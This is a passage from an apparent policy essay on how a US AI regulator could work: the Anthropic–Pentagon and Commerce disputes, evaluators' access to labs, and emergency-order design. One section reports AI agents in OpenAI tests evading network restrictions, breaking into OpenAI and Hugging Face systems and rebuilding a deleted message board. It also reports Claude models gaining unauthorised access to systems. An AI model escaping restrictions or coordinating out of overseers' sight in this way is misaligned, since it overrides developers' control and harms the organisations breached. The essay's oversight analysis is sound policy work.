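Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California held that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted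 the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

In the other dispute, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An executive order the same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

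An American AI regulator would therefore have to deal with at least two powerful departments. The Pentagon is a customer, and it can punish a supplier that insists on conditions. Commerce promotes American industry and can also take a model off the market. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would also have Commerce license the organisations that check frontier developers. If the regulator could not give directions to either department, a company might satisfy the regulator and still lose its contracts or have its model taken off the market.

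Most AI laws exempt national security. The EU's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. A similar exemption in American law would prevent the regulator from overseeing autonomous weapons, and probably also surveillance run by an intelligence agency. The exemption would not cover welfare, tax or ordinary policing, so a regulator subject to it could still have stopped a welfare scheme like Robodebt.

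A regulator could also try to reach military uses indirectly, by giving directions to the developer. But if it ordered every developer to keep the ability to shut down its models remotely, a company that obeyed would have the kind of influence over its models that the Pentagon described as a security risk. The law would have to specify whether the regulator's demand or the Pentagon's prevails. India's air quality Act settles conflicts between its commission and state governments, but the commission must still obey the central government. An American AI regulator could easily end up in the same position, and the president can also fire its members.

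A narrower exemption would do less damage. It could cover a named system for a limited time and require the signature of the agency's head. *Who Can Say No?* proposes that secrecy should apply to the content of a decision record and never to its existence. If the same rule applied to exemptions, the regulator could publish how many each agency had claimed. A president determined to avoid supervision could still exempt everything, but the number would be public, and Congress could respond through the agencies' budgets.

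### What outside evaluators can see

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. *Who Can Say No?* reports that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. When OpenAI deleted the message board the agents had been using, they built another within days of the tests resuming.

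After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. It could do this only because it had kept the transcripts, whereas Boeing had no record of who had removed a door plug. An outside investigator would need the same kind of evidence: logs, the models themselves and records of how the company uses them internally. An authority that only examined products on the market would see very little of this evidence.

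Some evaluators can now see this evidence because the companies let them. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a trial assessment, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. As of 5 October, both were still seeking strict control over what the evaluators could publish, according to The Indian Express.

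Anthropic then softened its terms. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Goodfire and two other organisations that test models, Apollo Research and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord, voluntary promises several AI companies had made to the government.

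The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo at OpenAI differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Length | Anthropic promised permanent access for evaluators | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about whether models secretly work against the company |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | OpenAI approves the employees in advance; Apollo can suggest others |
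| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds for security, trade secrets or technical reasons |
| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can remove material in narrow categories | OpenAI can remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Objections | METR can publicly question what Anthropic removed | Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions |

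Anthropic's other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing one chapter of a risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

Apollo also may not publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for this kind of work yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That is reasonable for a first attempt, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". thezvi notes that none of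 the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

METR's first major report on Anthropic's internal data, published in November, shows what voluntary access can achieve and its limits. The report came from a separate project that began before the embedding. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, over 11 weeks, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. Much of the evidence came from models that Anthropic had never released, so outsiders could not have discovered this from its products. But Anthropic removed a lot from the published version, including some of the findings that METR said "most informed our conclusions about risk" (quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). In the trial earlier that year, METR had generally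 been able to state that nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but not from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. Kalkar and colleagues would give the full report to the company and an oversight body, and publish a shorter statement of the result and its limits. They would also let evaluators conclude that there was too little evidence to judge, so that a company could not get a better result by withholding evidence.

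Compulsory access would mostly help when a company and an investigator disagree. OpenAI chooses its assessors, agrees the subject with them and can decide not to renew the arrangement. A regulator with a statutory power to question staff could interview witnesses without the company's approval. This matters because employees may be more careful after OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. The ostensible reason was that they had shared information improperly during an outside collaboration.

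On the other hand, someone stationed inside a company can notice problems that a formal demand would miss. The Australian Ombudsman's experience in 2017 shows how much can depend on the exact wording of a request. The European Commission can demand access to a model and its source code, but it has no comparable daily presence inside a company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank cannot choose or remove its examiners, and they report to a regulator that can give the bank orders. But *Who Can Say No?* points out that banking supervision also began as a voluntary agreement and became law later.

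A statute could therefore keep evaluators working inside the companies and add the power to compel cooperation. Illinois has taken a small step in this direction by requiring large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The work should probably stay on the companies' premises, because a regulator that held several developers' secrets would be an obvious target for theft. METR reported two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes nobody obtained sensitive information.

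### Progress during an 18-month inquiry

METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026 METR reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure, and it put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If that rate continued, the time horizon would double five times during an 18-month inquiry, a 32-fold increase. The best models might go from a time horizon of eight hours to one of 256 hours, which is more than six working weeks.

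The same sum, 2 to the power of the number of months divided by 3.6, gives an idea of how slow the older procedures would be for frontier AI:

| Procedure | Approximate length | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Ombudsman's Robodebt investigation | 3 months | 1.8 times |
| South Korea's new regulator without a valid meeting | 6 months | 3 times |
| Door-plug investigation | 17 months | 26 times |
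| Enforcing the Nkandla remedy | 24 months | 100 times |

These figures could be much too high for real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons are measured on tasks with clear right answers, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show slower growth on the messier tasks their staff do. If the true doubling time were twice as long, the factor for 18 months would be less than 6. Being able to do tasks 32 times as long also doesn't make a model 32 times as dangerous.

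Even a factor of 6 would mean the inquiry reported on models the company had long since replaced. Its findings might still be useful, since careless supervision and missing logs can persist from one model to the next. But somebody has to deal with the immediate danger during the inquiry, as the FAA did after the door-plug accident. An AI regulator would need either a power such as the emergency orders in Sunstein's proposal or another body ready to act.

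### Emergency orders

Suppose that pausing a model costs its users and developer $1 billion, and prevents $100 billion of harm if the suspected danger is real. Acting early is then worth the cost if the chance of real danger is above 1 percent. But a regulator that acted whenever the chance was 1 percent would be mistaken 99 times in 100, and companies and courts would soon stop taking its warnings seriously. A pause of a few days costs less than one of several months, so a short order is easier to justify on weak evidence.

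A very high threshold avoids most mistakes but can make the power useless. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government could act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May would probably not have met this threshold, because nobody yet understood what it meant. A regulator could have a lower threshold for ordering a company to preserve its logs or disconnect a test from the internet, since such orders cost the company much less than withdrawing a product. These orders would also need to cover internal systems, because the agents that reached Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests.

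Abuse is the harder problem. A government could use an emergency order to punish a company it dislikes, and the Californian court's finding of retaliation against Anthropic suggests that this is plausible. The June export-control order shows that the American government can already remove a model from the market quickly. Giving a regulator this power would be an improvement only if it came with better safeguards.

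Stock exchanges stop trading automatically when prices move beyond a level fixed in advance. *Who Can Say No?* cites this as a precedent for AI. Fixed triggers are harder to manipulate than a minister's judgement, but they work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen and can measure. For other dangers, a law could let the regulator's chair issue an order for three days and require a board vote to extend it to two weeks. A longer order would need a court's approval. The company should immediately get written reasons and be able to appeal, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime.

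The court's role is especially important in the United States, where the president can now dismiss the chair and the board but not the judge. Judges would need access to the regulator's evidence and some technical help, since they would have only two weeks to learn how a frontier model works. They would still make mistakes, and an order that lapsed too soon could let a dangerous model back into use.
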